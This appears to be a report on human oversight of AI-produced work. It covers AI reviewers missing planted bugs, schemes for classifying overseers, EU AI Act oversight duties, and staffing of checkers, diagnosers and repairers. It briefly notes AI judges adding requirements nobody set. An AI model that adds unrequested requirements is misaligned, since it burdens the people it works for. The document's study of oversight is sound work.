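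Having a different model review the code doesn't help if both models lack knowledge of the relevant rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions and found that AI reviewers caught the bugs between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on how obscure the subject was. Claude reviewed a function for estimating rates five times. Each time, it questioned whether the data was in order, missed that the estimation method was wrong, and called the code correct. Detection rates still ranged from 0% to 100% when four models from three families were used.

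Executable tests are a stronger check because their results don't depend on a model's judgment. But an AI that writes both the filter and its tests may overlook partial refunds in both. A person can reduce this risk by choosing some of the test cases before seeing the AI's work.

A formal proof covers every permitted input instead of a few examples. In the Eiffel experiment, each program came with a contract, which states what must be true before and after the code runs. For a bank deposit, the contract might require that the amount isn't negative and that the new balance equals the old balance plus the amount. A prover then tries to show that the code always meets the contract. If the contract for the sales report defined sales as all paid orders, the faulty filter could pass the proof check, because it does what the contract requires.

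Outside data can expose an error in the assumptions. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer only when it also had the three source passages. Similarly, the retailer's bank total can expose an error even if every AI tool involved has misunderstood refunds.

### What remains for the person

People still have to define what counts as correct. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which several AI critics check work before a user sees it. Errors got past all of them in 41 of 522 sessions. Some of this work was technically correct but didn't match the user's unstated preferences, and some depended on context that the critics didn't have. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed some incorrect AI comments on the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge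 about the project. A manager can give both the agent and its critics a rule to apply by writing down that refunded orders don't count and which month a late refund should be subtracted from.

People also have to settle disputed flags. AI judges sometimes accept partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes add requirements that nobody set. Most of the false alarms in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* concerned behaviour that was also in the project's official correction. In such cases, the AI reviewer may be wrong, or the official correction may have a fault that nobody noticed. If the requirement is unclear, adding more AI reviewers' votes can't settle which is true. The person who decides needs to know the purpose of the work and have the authority to change the requirement.

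Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. If the retailer pays commissions on $520,000 of sales, the managers will want to know who approved the report and why. The critic's approval is a poor reason if nobody compared the total with the bank records. The person who approves the report needs to know which checks the tools ran and which flags someone dismissed, and must be able to hold the report back.

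## How should oversight roles be classified?

Employers and regulators often call the person who checks an AI's work a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that it can mean an annotator who labels examples selected by a learning system or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, adds people who set goals, approve plans, confirm transactions and investigate incidents. People in these roles see different information, so someone who approves an agent's overall plan, for example, can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step.

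Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting these jobs. One way to test a scheme is to see whether it puts people who need different skills into different classes. Suppose the retailer's agent finishes its sales report at nine and sends it to the managers at noon unless someone stops it. Three people may act in between:

- A clerk compares the total of every report with the bank's figure and tells the finance manager if they differ. The clerk can't hold back or change anything.
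- An engineer, whom the manager calls in after a flag, searches the record of the agent's run and names the faulty step and its cause.
- A specialist in the company's accounts rewrites the faulty parts and puts the corrected report in place of the agent's.

### Position in the loop

The most familiar scheme classifies people by their position relative to the system. As *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual terms, a person in the loop takes an active part while the system is working, a person on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary, and a person in command decides what the system does at a high level.

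By these definitions, the clerk, the engineer and the specialist are on the loop, and the director who chose to have an agent write the report is in command. But *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites an expert group that defines people as in the loop if they are involved in every decision and on it if they monitor the system's overall operation. The clerk checks every report, so the clerk is in the loop by this definition, while the more highly trained engineer and specialist remain on it.

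### What happens if the person does nothing

Laux proposed sorting overseers by their causal contribution instead. First-degree overseers can affect the initial decision, like a doctor who chooses a treatment after seeing an AI's suggestion. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors, review or correct a decision afterwards. Meta's Oversight Board does this when it restores a post the company has removed.

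Baum and Laux sharpened the distinction. If a process can't produce any output without a person's contribution, they call that person's involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. If the process produces its output anyway, but the person can prevent, modify or override it, the involvement is corrective, and the person is more like a switch. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels: at level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the step from 5 to 6 is a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more increase in the machine's authority. The difference matters when the person is ill, because the retailer then gets no report if it needs their approval, but gets every report unchecked if they only hold a veto.

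Corrective involvement also varies in timing. Synchronous overseers can act before an output takes effect, and asynchronous overseers review past outputs to improve later ones. Anticipatory overseers set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves. For instance, nobody can correct a self-driving car's emergency braking while it happens, but someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

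The clerk, the engineer and the specialist all have corrective and synchronous roles, because the report goes out by default and they can affect it before noon. In Laux's earlier scheme, all three are also first-degree if we treat the report that reaches the managers as the decision.

### Is a person who must approve everything an overseer?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor an AI consciously, and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. On their account, oversight is always corrective, since an overseer can step in but doesn't have to act for each output to appear. A person who must approve every output acts as a gate and is therefore a working part of the process. If that person clicks "approve" without judging the outputs, there is no oversight, even though a human is involved.

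People who approve an agent's actions all day tend to stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve and keep approving prompts so that the agent can carry on.

But someone with three hours to veto a report can ignore it just as easily. An attentive approver, who looks at every output and can stop a bad one before it does harm, seems to be an excellent overseer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts approval checkpoints as human oversight, although it adds that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long tasks. The human oversight article in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required at least two people to confirm decisions based on remote biometric identification. Laux himself classed constitutive involvement as a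 form of oversight in 2023.

Baum and Laux answer that one person can hold two roles. The driver of a self-driving car is a gate for the destination, which the car can't set alone, and a switch for the driving, which the driver can take over. Similarly, an approver who also monitors the system is an overseer because of the monitoring, not the approval. They warn that the roles can conflict, since a person who runs a process may lack the critical distance to judge it. They suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or showing approvers where their decisions differ from independent benchmarks.

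This answer suits the driver, who does different things in each role. It is less convincing for a careful approver who can intervene only by withholding approval. Splitting that one act between two roles preserves the definition, but the person still does the same thing. The argument still shows that a required signature is not evidence of checking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers, instead of recording that an approval button exists.

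### Stages of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) classifies oversight roles by what overseers do at each stage of a repeating loop in which people monitor a system, assess risk, decide what to do and intervene.

One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect areas and gives a probability for each scan. A radiologist monitors the tool by comparing its output with the image and the patient's history. On finding an error, the radiologist assesses whether it could harm the patient, decides to override the tool, and intervenes by changing the report it generated. Other people go through the same four stages more slowly and with different powers:

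| Layer | Who oversees | What they need to be good at | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting on scans | Reading head scans and recognising the tool's typical failures | Ignore, override or correct an output, and alert other clinicians |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Auditing, investigating incidents and assessing clinical risk | Restrict or suspend the tool, or require retraining |
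| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Regulation, auditing and evaluating safety | Impose sanctions or withdraw certification |

The radiologist is both the tool's user and its overseer. Writing such roles down can expose gaps. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of its two official overseers would act because they shared responsibility.

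The loop has no separate stage for finding causes. In the real-time layer this hardly matters, because a radiologist can override a false alarm without knowing why the tool raised it. In the systemic layer, people have to work out whether a cluster of errors comes from a gradual change in the tool's performance, unsuitable data or poorly trained users. The framework treats this work as part of assessing risk, which is also the closest match for the role of the retailer's engineer. The clerk monitors and the specialist intervenes, but the line between those roles is unclear because the framework also counts flagging a case as an intervention.

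### What the person is there for

Oversight roles can be classified by purpose, because two people can do the same thing for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes for which a law might require a human. The last column below is this report's judgement about whether each purpose depends on the person's ability to find faults.

| Purpose | What the person is there to do | Depends on finding faults? |
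|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt outputs to unusual cases or counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Partly |
| Dignitary | Spare people from having a machine alone decide about them | Not necessarily |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the result | Yes, if the responsibility is to be fair |
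| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Help other people use the system | No |

One person can serve several of these purposes, and a bad checker can still serve some of them. A rule that a human must approve each high-frequency trade would slow trading even if the human understood nothing about the trades. An approver who rubber-stamps decisions may therefore provide friction but no oversight in Baum and Laux's sense. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. They advise policymakers to say which purpose they intend a person to serve, because otherwise nobody can judge whether adding the person has worked.

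People assigned to correct errors don't necessarily correct them well, either. Michigan once used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not account for the whole difference.

The clerk, the engineer and the specialist all have the same purpose, which is to correct errors.

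### How much the person's answers can change

Chiodo and colleagues borrow their classes from the theory of computation. They treat the AI as a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source, which computer scientists call an oracle. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as a real query only if different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible. The power to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three main kinds of set-up:

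- In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. The person can stop it, but if it finishes, its output is the same whoever was watching.
- In an endpoint action, the program makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In an involved interaction, the program makes several real queries, possibly without a fixed limit, and works on between the answers.

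If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, choosing one is an endpoint action. If the driver and planner work out the timing, stops and type of route together, they have an involved interaction.

The formal classes do not account for what people can manage in practice. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a planner could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of every possible combination of answers. That list would have 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, which is too many for any driver to use.

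In the sales example, the clerk does trivial monitoring at most, and the specialist performs an endpoint action, because the rewritten report becomes the output. The engineer's class depends on who uses the diagnosis, even though the engineer's work is the same either way. The diagnosis is a real query if the agent reruns the work from the step the engineer named, but not if the specialist uses it, because then the engineer's answer never goes back to the agent.

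Chiodo and colleagues also disagree with Baum and Laux about approvers. If the clerk's signature became compulsory but the clerk could only sign or refuse, Baum and Laux would put the clerk in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would still call the clerk's role trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop.

### Which schemes separate the three people?

| What the scheme sorts by | Clerk | Engineer | Specialist |
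|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In or on the loop, depending on the definition | On the loop | On the loop |
| Degree of oversight | First | First | First |
| Causal contribution | Corrective | Corrective | Corrective |
| Stage | Monitors, and intervenes by flagging | No stage of their own; closest to assessing risk | Intervenes by correcting |
| Purpose | Correcting errors | Correcting errors | Correcting errors |
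| Computational form | Trivial monitoring | Depends on who uses the diagnosis | Endpoint action |

Only stage and computational form consistently separate the clerk from the specialist, and neither has a clear place for the engineer. These limits are reasonable in schemes designed for other questions, such as who could have prevented a harmful decision, but an employer can't use the schemes alone to decide whom to hire.

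A person's position is an especially poor guide to their competence. If the retailer makes the clerk's signature compulsory, the clerk changes from a switch into a gate but is no more competent than before. Laux puts doctors, judges and lightly trained content moderators in the same class. People in different positions may also need different kinds of knowledge. In Laux's example, a doctor using an AI system has to know medicine, while an auditor of the same system may need advanced statistics to find bias in its recommendations.

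People with the same causal position can differ in how much their judgement depends on the AI. Baum and Laux call this second dimension cognitive integration, and they added it because causal position does not capture it. They compare a judge who sees a risk score before sentencing with a surgeon who sees AI-labelled tissue through an augmented-reality display. Both are gates, but the judge could reach a view without the score, whereas the surgeon's judgement depends on what the display shows. The surgeon may therefore find it harder to notice when the display is wrong.

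A person's authority to act on a fault is more informative. Chiodo and colleagues observe that someone who has to correct an output must be about as capable as the machine at the original task, whereas someone who can abort the task only has to recognise an error. A one-line patch can take less skill than this implies, but the distinction suggests classifying people by their authority as well as their task.

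### Crossing the task with the authority

The table below classifies oversight roles. It is a new synthesis, not a published scheme, and no study has tested it. Authority to report lets a person tell someone else who is able to act. Authority to halt lets them hold back or stop the work, and authority to change lets them alter or replace it. Authority to approve means the work can't go ahead without their agreement.

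| Task | Authority | Knowledge | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Report | What the output should agree with | The output, a reference and someone who will act | A short check before anyone relies on the output |
| Flag | Halt | What the output should agree with, and what a needless stop costs | The output, a reference and a way to stop it | Enough to act before release or an irreversible step |
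| Flag | Change | Which replacement is safe, such as a rerun or an earlier version | Controls for rerunning or restoring the work | A new run and a new check |
| Flag | Approve | Every requirement the output must meet | The whole output, references for it and a real right to refuse | A full check of every output, including the correct ones |
| Diagnose | Report | How the AI made the work and how such work usually fails | The record of the run, with intermediate results | Often hours, so someone may need to hold the output |
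| Diagnose | Halt | Which other outputs could have the same cause | The run record and a way to stop those outputs | Enough to act before the next run |
| Diagnose | Change | Which change would confirm or refute the suspected cause | A copy of the process to alter and rerun | Several trial runs |
| Diagnose | Approve | How to recognise a wrong explanation | The evidence for the diagnosis | A review before the repair begins |
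| Repair | Report | What the correct version looks like and what depends on it | The work and its requirements, without permission to edit | Enough to write and explain a proposed correction |
| Repair | Halt | Which later work is unsafe to use during the repair | A way to stop everything that uses the faulty work | From the start of the repair until the recheck ends |
| Repair | Change | What the correct version looks like and how to avoid damaging the rest | Permission to edit the work and any copies | The correction, the rerun and the recheck |
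| Repair | Approve | How to tell that the correction works and has broken nothing else | The old and new versions, and tests | A separate recheck of each correction |

The three people fall into different rows of the table. The clerk flags and reports, the engineer diagnoses and reports, and the specialist repairs and changes. The table also shows the problem with requiring the clerk's signature. The clerk knows that two totals should agree, but approving the report also means vouching for its regional figures, charts and summary.

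The radiologist falls under several rows, flagging the tool's error and then repairing the report, but does not diagnose the tool. A safety team diagnoses when it traces a cluster of errors and halts when it suspends the tool.

A person can meet the knowledge requirement and still lack access or time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors knew the subject and reported what the assistant did badly, but their feedback changed its behaviour only once during the study. They remained unsure whether their work mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. Chiodo and colleagues describe a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018, in which the driver had full authority to brake but the car gave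 its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

The table leaves out motivation. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 seminar, lists four things that make an overseer effective: access to the relevant information, power to affect the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. A bored or frightened approver could meet every requirement in the table and still approve a faulty report.

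A reviewer who flags errors by redoing the work is harder to place in the table. For example, an accountant might prepare the sales report again and report any difference in the totals. This accountant belongs in the same row as the clerk because they have the same task and authority. But the accountant needs to know how to produce the whole report, needs access to every order, and may take an hour where the clerk takes minutes.

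The table can handle this only if its rows describe tasks instead of whole jobs. The accountant first prepares a reference, which counts as production, and then uses it to flag errors. The retailer could split the job and have the accountant prepare the second report and the clerk compare the totals. The flagging row's requirements apply only when a reference already exists, so an employer who looked only at that row would badly underestimate the cost.

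Silent faults cause a similar problem when there is no reference to check against and nobody redoes the work. The person then has to guess what to test, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. This requires some of the knowledge listed in the diagnosis rows, even if the person only has the authority to report faults.

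## Who should be given which role?

An employer who knows what each task demands still has to decide who will do it, how much time they get and what they may do about a fault. The European Union's AI Act limits who may oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can have a loan among high-risk uses. The retailer's sales report wouldn't normally count, but a tool that ranks its job applicants would, even if a person made the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding it can't make a system low-risk.

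The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
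- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

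Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer chooses the overseers, who must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these terms, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

No employer has to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives hiring and credit assessment as examples of stand-alone uses, and medical devices and toys as examples of products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public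 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The same regulation weakened Article 4, the AI literacy rule for all AI systems. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation left Article 26 unchanged, so people who oversee high-risk systems will still need competence and training for that job. A general course on AI would be poor evidence of either, given that 20 hours of training didn't stop planted errors from misleading the doctors in Pakistan.

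### What the Act leaves open

The Act covers flagging and halting more fully than diagnosis and repair, which it mostly assigns to the provider.

| Task | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, and deployers must monitor the system | How many outputs to check, and what share of faults a checker may miss |
| Halting | Overseers must be able to stop the system, and deployers must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it | Who may hold back a single output, and who may restart the system |
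| Diagnosis | The provider must investigate the causes of such a risk or of a serious incident | Who traces an ordinary wrong output |
| Repair | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Who corrects a single output, and who checks the correction |

The Commission's text of *Article 20* and, for serious incidents, *Article 73* sets out the provider's duties. It makes sense for the provider to diagnose faults because it usually knows most about how the system works. The deployer helps by reporting problems and keeping the system's logs for at least six months. But these articles don't require anyone to find out why an output is wrong unless it points to a breach of the rules or a risk of this kind.

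A company can also become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that this happens when it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent to sift CVs. If the retailer did that, it would have a duty to investigate and correct faults in the system, so it would need someone able to do both.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is. The omission seems reasonable for a law that covers both exam scoring and medical devices, since no single job title would suit every use. A bigger gap is that an employer could appoint a well-qualified person who misses most of the faults. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it still is to define when oversight is effective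 or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Technical standards may eventually help providers, but most were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report.

### Matching people to the work

For most AI work, employers have to decide for themselves who gets which role. They can start by considering whether the likely faults are visible or silent. If automatic tests already expose most faults, people are more useful for diagnosing faults than for flagging them. For silent faults, a checker with little training is enough if there is an outside reference to check the output against. Otherwise the employer needs someone who knows the work, and that person should usually begin the diagnosis too.

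Access to source material can matter more than seniority. A person who sees only an AI's summary of a contract can look for contradictions in it but can't tell whether the summary left out a clause. Before hiring a more expensive checker, an employer should see whether the present one would do better with the contract as well.

Higher stakes justify more checking, and work whose effects are hard to reverse has to be checked before it is used. A clerk could check a sales report shortly after its release, but someone has to check commission payments or letters to customers before an agent sends them. Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm. *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026), an article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj in the Jamaica Gleaner, describes how Dutch tax authorities used algorithms to flag families for suspected benefit fraud. They wrongly accused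 tens of thousands of parents and pushed some into bankruptcy, which a later apology or refund couldn't fully undo.

When an AI produces a large volume of work, people can't check all of it carefully. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors the AI was prone to, focusing on borderline cases, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Looking for the AI's typical errors is sensible, but choosing enjoyable tests could leave the hardest ones unchecked, so it is safer for a manager to decide which outputs get a close check and to include some at random in case the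 AI fails in an unexpected way.

The checker should also be independent of whoever produced the work. An analyst who forgot about refunds when writing the agent's instructions may forget them again when reading the report. Checkers can also lose their independence from the AI. McClune cites a report that OpenAI had fired several contractors hired to grade its model's answers because they had AI do the grading. Independence can conflict with knowledge, because the person who knows most about a piece of work is often the one who commissioned it. That person can check routine work against a reference, but when a mistake would be serious, a colleague should check the work too.

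Four examples show how these considerations combine. The role assignments are suggestions that follow from the evidence so far, and no study has compared them with alternatives.

| Work | What matters most | Possible assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales report | Faults are silent, but there is a bank total and the report can wait | A clerk compares the totals and can hold the report; an analyst diagnoses |
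| AI-written change to a program | Tests expose some faults but not others | A developer who didn't instruct the agent thinks of further cases to test, and diagnoses any that fail |
| Agent that pays commissions | Payments are hard to reverse | A payroll employee with access to the orders approves unusually large payments in advance |
| Ranking of job applicants | Faults are silent, there is no simple reference, and people may lose a job | An experienced recruiter reads a sample of applications, including rejected ones, and can override the ranking |

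### Where extra effort helps most

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a week, of which 50 are wrong. Checkers flag half of the wrong ones, diagnosers find the fault in 80% of those, and repairers correct 95% of the faults that the diagnosers find:

50 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 19

The other 31 stay wrong, 25 because nobody flagged them. The checkers also flag 10% of the 950 correct outputs, which is 95 false alarms, so the diagnosers receive 120 cases a week. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the programming studies, where people missed many faults and fixed most of those they found.

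| Change | Cases for the diagnosers | Faults put right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 19 |
| Perfect repair | 120 | 20 |
| Perfect diagnosis | 120 | about 24 |
| Checkers flag 70% of wrong outputs, with no more false alarms | 130 | about 27 |
| Checkers flag 70% of wrong outputs and 25% of correct ones | about 273 | about 27, with enough diagnosers |

A better repairer would fix at most one more fault a week, whereas raising the checkers' hit rate to 70% would lead to about eight more being fixed. Giving checkers a good reference might raise the hit rate without adding false alarms. Telling them to be more suspicious would probably raise both the hit rate and false alarms, and if they wrongly flagged 25% of correct outputs instead of 10%, the diagnosers' load would more than double.

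At 20 minutes per case, 120 cases take 40 hours, which is full-time work for one diagnoser. About 273 cases take 91 hours. If the employer still has only one diagnoser, and that person takes cases in random order, they will get through 120 cases containing about 15 of the 35 wrong outputs. The team will then fix about 12 faults instead of 19. Making checkers more suspicious can therefore leave more faults unfixed.

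With enough diagnosers, the extra 51 hours of work correct between seven and eight more faults, at nearly seven hours per fault. The extra work is worthwhile if a missed fault wastes more time than that, as in the example of patching and redoing, where it wasted ten hours.

Five of the 25 flagged faults also go undiagnosed each week. The employer doesn't have to release those outputs. Someone can redo them by hand if the evidence behind each flag shows that the output is wrong.

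### One person or several tiers

One person who flagged, diagnosed and repaired everything would have all the context and would see which suspicions turned out to be right. But if a first look takes three minutes, checking 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours, and the diagnoses take another 40. The employer would need at least two people with the full range of skills, and they would spend more than half their time reading outputs, most of them correct.

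In a tiered arrangement, less specialised checkers look at everything and escalate what they flag. Suppose a checker costs $25 an hour and an analyst $60. Having analysts do all 90 hours of checking costs $5,400 a week, while having checkers look first costs $3,650. If the checkers have a good reference and flag as well as the analysts would, the employer saves $1,750 a week without a loss in quality.

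Checkers may do worse if they have no reference. If they flag 30% of the wrong outputs instead of 50%, the team fixes about 11 faults a week instead of 19. The employer saves about $1,950 because there are fewer cases to diagnose, but this pays off only if each extra missed fault costs less than about $260. Tiers therefore suit work that people can check against a reference, but cost more than they save when flagging takes the same knowledge as diagnosis.

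A middle tier can filter out false alarms. Suppose the suspicious checkers send about 273 flags to a colleague who spends three minutes on each, dismisses 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the real faults. About 81 cases then go to diagnosis. Sorting and diagnosis together take just over 40 hours, about as long as diagnosis took at the start, and the team fixes about 25 faults instead of 19. This gain depends on the colleague having information the checkers lacked. Someone who only rereads the same output would probably dismiss more real faults.

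### The power to stop the line

At Toyota, a factory worker who notices a defect may stop the production line without knowing the cause. A supervisor comes immediately to deal with the defect, and the company then looks for the root cause and changes the process so the defect doesn't recur.

The retailer could apply this rule by letting the clerk hold back the sales report when the totals differ. If the clerk could only tell the finance manager, the report might go out at noon while the manager was still in a meeting. Once the report is held, an analyst can look for the cause while the managers wait, and a programmer can change the filter before next month's run.

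Stopping too often causes needless delays. If the checkers in the staffing example could hold every output they flagged, 95 of their 120 stops each week would delay correct outputs. That is acceptable if releasing a wrong output is more than about four times as bad as delaying a correct one. Delaying a sales report by a day does little harm, so the clerk should be able to hold it. Stopping a system that dispatches ambulances could itself be dangerous, so whoever can stop it needs to know how to send ambulances without it.

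How much work an employee stops can also depend on the evidence. One mismatched total justifies holding one report, while the same mismatch in reports from several branches justifies pausing the agent. Employees will use this power only if their manager doesn't punish them for an honest false alarm.

### What gets lost in a handover

One objection to dividing the work is that each handover loses information. The clerk may have noticed that the $40,000 gap appeared only after a product recall, but an analyst who receives a ticket that reads "total wrong" has to rediscover this.

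A better ticket would prevent much of the loss. It should include the output, the expected and actual values, the reference, anything unusual the checker noticed and anything the checker has ruled out. The employer should also save the record of the run automatically, because a checker may not know which parts of it matter. The analyst should give the programmer the diagnosis, the evidence for the cause, a list of other outputs that may have the same fault, and an example that should work after the repair.

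When reviewers are unsure how to judge an AI's output, a short discussion is a better handover than a form. In the field study of tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations, Faas and colleagues found that the tutors were unsure what good behaviour looked like. One tutor saw something as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. A ticket that recorded only "problem" would leave out that doubt. One tutor passed some difficult decisions to the course's teaching assistants, and another saved conversations to discuss with them or with fellow tutors.

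Writing tickets also takes time. At five minutes each, 120 flags take ten hours a week. When a fault takes less time to fix than to describe, the person who found it should fix it if they can. But a second person may not share the first one's mistaken assumptions, which partly makes up for the time lost by dividing the work. Diagnosers should tell checkers which flags were right, so that checkers learn what they are good at spotting.

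### How organisations divide the work now

Many programmers who use AI agents flag faults themselves and have the agent do much of the diagnosis and repair. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they worked. From these, they identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the files that guide the agent in later tasks.

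None of the stages is called diagnosis. After a review, developers either told the agent what to change or made the change themselves, usually because it was simple or quicker to do by hand. One said that when there is a bug, "I just tell it there's a bug, and it usually fixes it." Only flagging the fault saves time if the developer can recognise a good fix, but it gives them little practice at finding causes.

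Park and colleagues then studied 102 discussion threads on Reddit. In the 30 threads they coded first, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision:

| Stage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 366 |
| Updating guidance files | 230 |
| Planning | 204 |
| Teaching | 127 |
| Waiting | 74 |
| Monitoring | 73 |
| Fixing by hand | 40 |

People wrote about reviewing nine times as often as about fixing by hand, which fits the evidence that finding faults is harder than correcting them. The ratio doesn't measure how they spent their time, since people may write most about what they find difficult, and the researchers chose threads rich in such passages.

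Developers in the threads also shifted work from the review to other stages. Some put more effort into the plan, for example by listing which files the agent must not touch. Others had one company's model criticise a plan written by another company's model until the two agreed. Updating the guidance files repairs the process, just as correcting the refund filter makes next month's report right as well. Park and colleagues observed some developers supervising other agents during long runs, and one watching YouTube. Doing something else is reasonable if the agent can't do anything irreversible in the meantime.

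Checking can be dull when it is a regular duty. The tutors in the field study had to review at least five conversations a week, and by the end all eight described the work as repetitive. They found it more worthwhile when they expected their comments to improve the assistant, but the lecturer held the comments back at first to check their quality. Better software helped a little by letting tutors choose which conversations to review, though a tutor who chooses the interesting ones may miss faults in the rest. The tutors also taught students, so people whose only job is oversight might find the repetition harder to tolerate.

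Other organisations are creating jobs that consist mainly of correcting AI work. Bhardwaj reports that these jobs vary widely in skill and pay. Some AI companies hire experienced professionals to check and improve their agents' work, while many translators now correct machine translations for less than they earned from translating. He fears that companies will send routine correction to low-wage countries. McClune describes senior staff who lost their jobs and came back as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. Neither article gives figures for how common these jobs are.

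Some translation agencies pay by the amount of text changed. This rewards the easiest part of the work, and an employer who pays this way may lose the people who are best at the hardest part, finding what to change.

### Blame without the means to act

People who oversee AI sometimes take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called these people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure the way the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has become the human in the loop for a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a drug that the patient shouldn't take, the nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

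*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who must consider 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book argues that approving a proposal doesn't make the reviewer legally accountable, because under EU data protection law accountability stays with the organisation that decides how to use the data, though it notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews it. Even if courts agree with the book, the organisation could discipline the reviewer.

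Restricting what overseers can do may not shift responsibility to the people who imposed the restriction. In an experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), reported in *Don't blame me*, an AI system limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible interventions. The overseers' views of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options. A court or an employer might judge differently.

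The complaint is right about many jobs, but it doesn't excuse every mistake. A clerk is fairly to blame if they had the bank total, enough time and the power to hold the report but didn't look, and not if they had to sign for regional figures without seeing the orders. In the staffing example, checkers who work carefully still miss 25 faults a week. The manager who accepted that hit rate is more responsible for those misses than the checker who handled the output. Judging checkers on whether they made the agreed checks is therefore fairer than judging them on each fault that got through.

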